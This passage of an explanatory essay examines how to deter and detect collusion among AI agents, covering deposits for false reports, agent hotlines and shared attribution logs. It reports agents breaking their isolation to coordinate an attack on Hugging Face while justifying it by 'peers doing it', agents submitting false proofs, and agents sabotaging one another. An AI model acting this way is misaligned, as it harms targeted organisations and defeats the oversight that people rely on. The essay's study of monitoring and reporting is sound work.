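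**False reports** need a separate penalty, because an agent could accuse a competitor to get it banned. Idowu and colleagues call for strong verification but warn that checking many reports could overwhelm a platform. One solution is to require a deposit from each reporter, which it loses if the check doesn't support its claim. Suppose the check confirms 70% of true reports and 10% of invented ones, the bounty is 5 points, and a false accuser gains another 10 if its competitor is banned. An invented report then earns 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 points on average and loses the deposit 90% of the time, so any deposit above 1.67 points deters it. A witness that is certain of what it saw would risk up to 11.67 points, and one that is only 50% sure would risk up to 3.33. A deposit of 2 points would stop the false accuser without deterring either witness. Schemes that score witnesses against one another could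 help where the platform has no evidence of its own, but colluding witnesses can defeat them.

Platforms can also make collusion harder to sustain by showing agents less information. Idowu and colleagues suggest sealed bids, delayed or aggregated results, and pseudonyms that change over time. The sugar refiners did the opposite when they made prices public to expose cheats. But changing pseudonyms would also hide defectors from honest agents, so the platform would have to keep track of real identities and impose the penalties itself.

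### Agents that watched others break the rules

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The incident shows how a large group of deployed models behaved when they could see one another breaking rules. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

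The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Some treated the others' behaviour as a reason to carry on. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, quotes one agent's justification as "peers doing it". Seeing others break a rule seems to have worked as permission rather than as a warning. OpenAI believes that training its agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents.

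Hardly any agent seems to have considered reporting the others to a person. When Anderson wrote in late August, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others. Cadena 3's *Lanzan líneas de contacto para que agentes de IA informen sobre conductas* quotes George Ingebretsen on METR's findings. He says that about five or six agents considered reporting and none did. That would be about 0.5% of the agents on the message board. The true number may be higher, because METR relied heavily on AI tools that were often unreliable, and its data didn't include all of the agents' communication.

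This isn't a good estimate of how often an ordinary agent would stay silent. As Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat on their own tasks. They also shared a goal. Leniency depends on members who would betray the group to save themselves, but METR found that some of these agents ran experiments that put their own success at risk to get information for the rest.

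Agents in a Google DeepMind experiment behaved differently. Cadena 3 reports that 100 agents were working on mathematical problems when one found a flaw that let it submit false solutions, and the trick spread. About a quarter of the agents turned against the cheats. They checked the false proofs, warned others, organised a boycott and complained to the organisers. When nobody responded, they alerted people through a tool meant for reporting software faults. In the end, 24 agents had reported cheating and 14 had cheated, which suggests that most of the 100 did neither.

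The two cases can't show why one group objected and the other didn't, because the models, their tasks and the ways they met all differed. The DeepMind agents did, however, have a channel they could use to complain to people.

Agents can also be too ready to intervene. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, agents had to convert the same shared code into different programming languages. Each treated the others as obstacles, and they often escalated to sabotage, so an agent that stops another may simply be defending its own task.

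### Hotlines for agents

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposed incident-reporting systems open to agents as well as people. By September 2026 two such services were in the news, and Euronews' *Got a rogue AI?* (2026) described the idea to a general audience as a way for agents to tell on each other.

Ryan Greenblatt runs the AI Contact Hotline, which is open only to AI systems. His public profile asks people to contact him some other way. He is chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research and one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. According to Cadena 3, he designed the hotline for agents that can read web pages but not send email. The other service, agenthotline.ai, takes reports from people and agents and lets them make their reports public.

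Neither rule about who may report is easy to enforce. Greenblatt publishes cryptographic keys, so an agent can check that it has reached him, but he can't use them to check that the sender is an AI or that its story is true. For that he would need evidence from outside the message, such as the operator's logs, and the complaint might be about the operator. A public report on agenthotline.ai at least gives the accused and other witnesses a chance to respond, though a false report could do damage before they respond.

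It is unclear how many genuine reports either service has received. Security expert Bruce Schneier, who doesn't run a hotline, has also received messages. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, Schneier (2026) reproduces an email whose sender claims to be an autonomous copy of Claude with 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10. The sender was either an agent with a financial goal of its own or a person posing as an agent, and either possibility would make a hotline operator cautious.

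These services let an agent report but give it nothing in return. Artificial Lawyer's *A Lawyer for AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to leniency. It argues that people admit wrongdoing to lawyers because what they say is protected, and presents yourhuman.ai as a human contact to whom agents could do the same. But a lawyer keeps a client's confession from the authorities, whereas leniency rewards a firm for confessing to them. A confidential channel might therefore receive more confessions but prevent less wrongdoing, unless it could pass on a warning without exposing the agent that gave it.

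### When nobody holds all the logs

OpenAI could give METR the messages and reasoning of hundreds of agents because it ran them all. A market in which every agent has a different owner has no such central record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organisation controls every agent, several organisations share a set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with no common authority.

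The two hospitals are in the middle situation. If A receives 30 crates instead of 50, the evidence about B is spread over at least four places:

| Who holds the record | What it contains | What is missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| A's hospital | A's order for 50 and delivery of 30 | Anything about B |
| B's hospital | B's instructions and its order for 70 | B's hospital gains by hiding or changing it |
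| The supplier | Both orders and deliveries | The supplier may want to hide its own warehouse losses |
| B's model provider | The requests and replies behind B's decision | Whether B's hospital sent a different order |

Reid and colleagues call it a broken attribution chain when nobody can link the records of agents' actions. They recommend a shared identity system, so that every logged action can be traced to an organisation that others can verify, and a shared log that shows any tampering. Each participant would sign the record of its own agents' actions.

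If B's hospital signs "ordered 50" and the supplier signs "B ordered 70", A knows that at least one record is wrong, but not which one. But neither the hospital nor the supplier can change its account after the dispute begins, and a delivery company's record might settle the matter. The organisations also need to define the terms in their records the same way. Reid and colleagues give the example of a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" that two companies interpret differently. In the glove market, "order" might or might not include emergency supplies.

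Even complete records from a pair of agents may not reveal a pattern across a market. A seller in an online marketplace can see that its own agent raised a price, which may look reasonable, but only someone who compares all the sellers can see that their prices are rising together. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. The programs had no explicit way to communicate, so an auditor reading their logs would have found no messages.

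The company that runs a colluding agent usually profits from it and has little reason to look for collusion. Reid and colleagues therefore want marketplace rules to make monitoring compulsory, require companies to share the results, and let the marketplace suspend trading automatically when prices move suspiciously. This works only if the marketplace is trustworthy and doesn't earn more when prices are high, as it would if it charged a percentage of sales.

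Companies have started to plan for some of this sharing. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a draft framework from more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike, that would require participants to disclose certain incidents and keep detailed records. The framework covers security incidents, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agent that quietly ordered too many gloves.

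Pooled records could also help a cartel detect cheating by its own members, as the Sugar Institute's public prices did. The marketplace could reduce this risk by keeping individual records confidential, publishing only delayed totals, and showing a buyer such as A only the entries relevant to its complaint.
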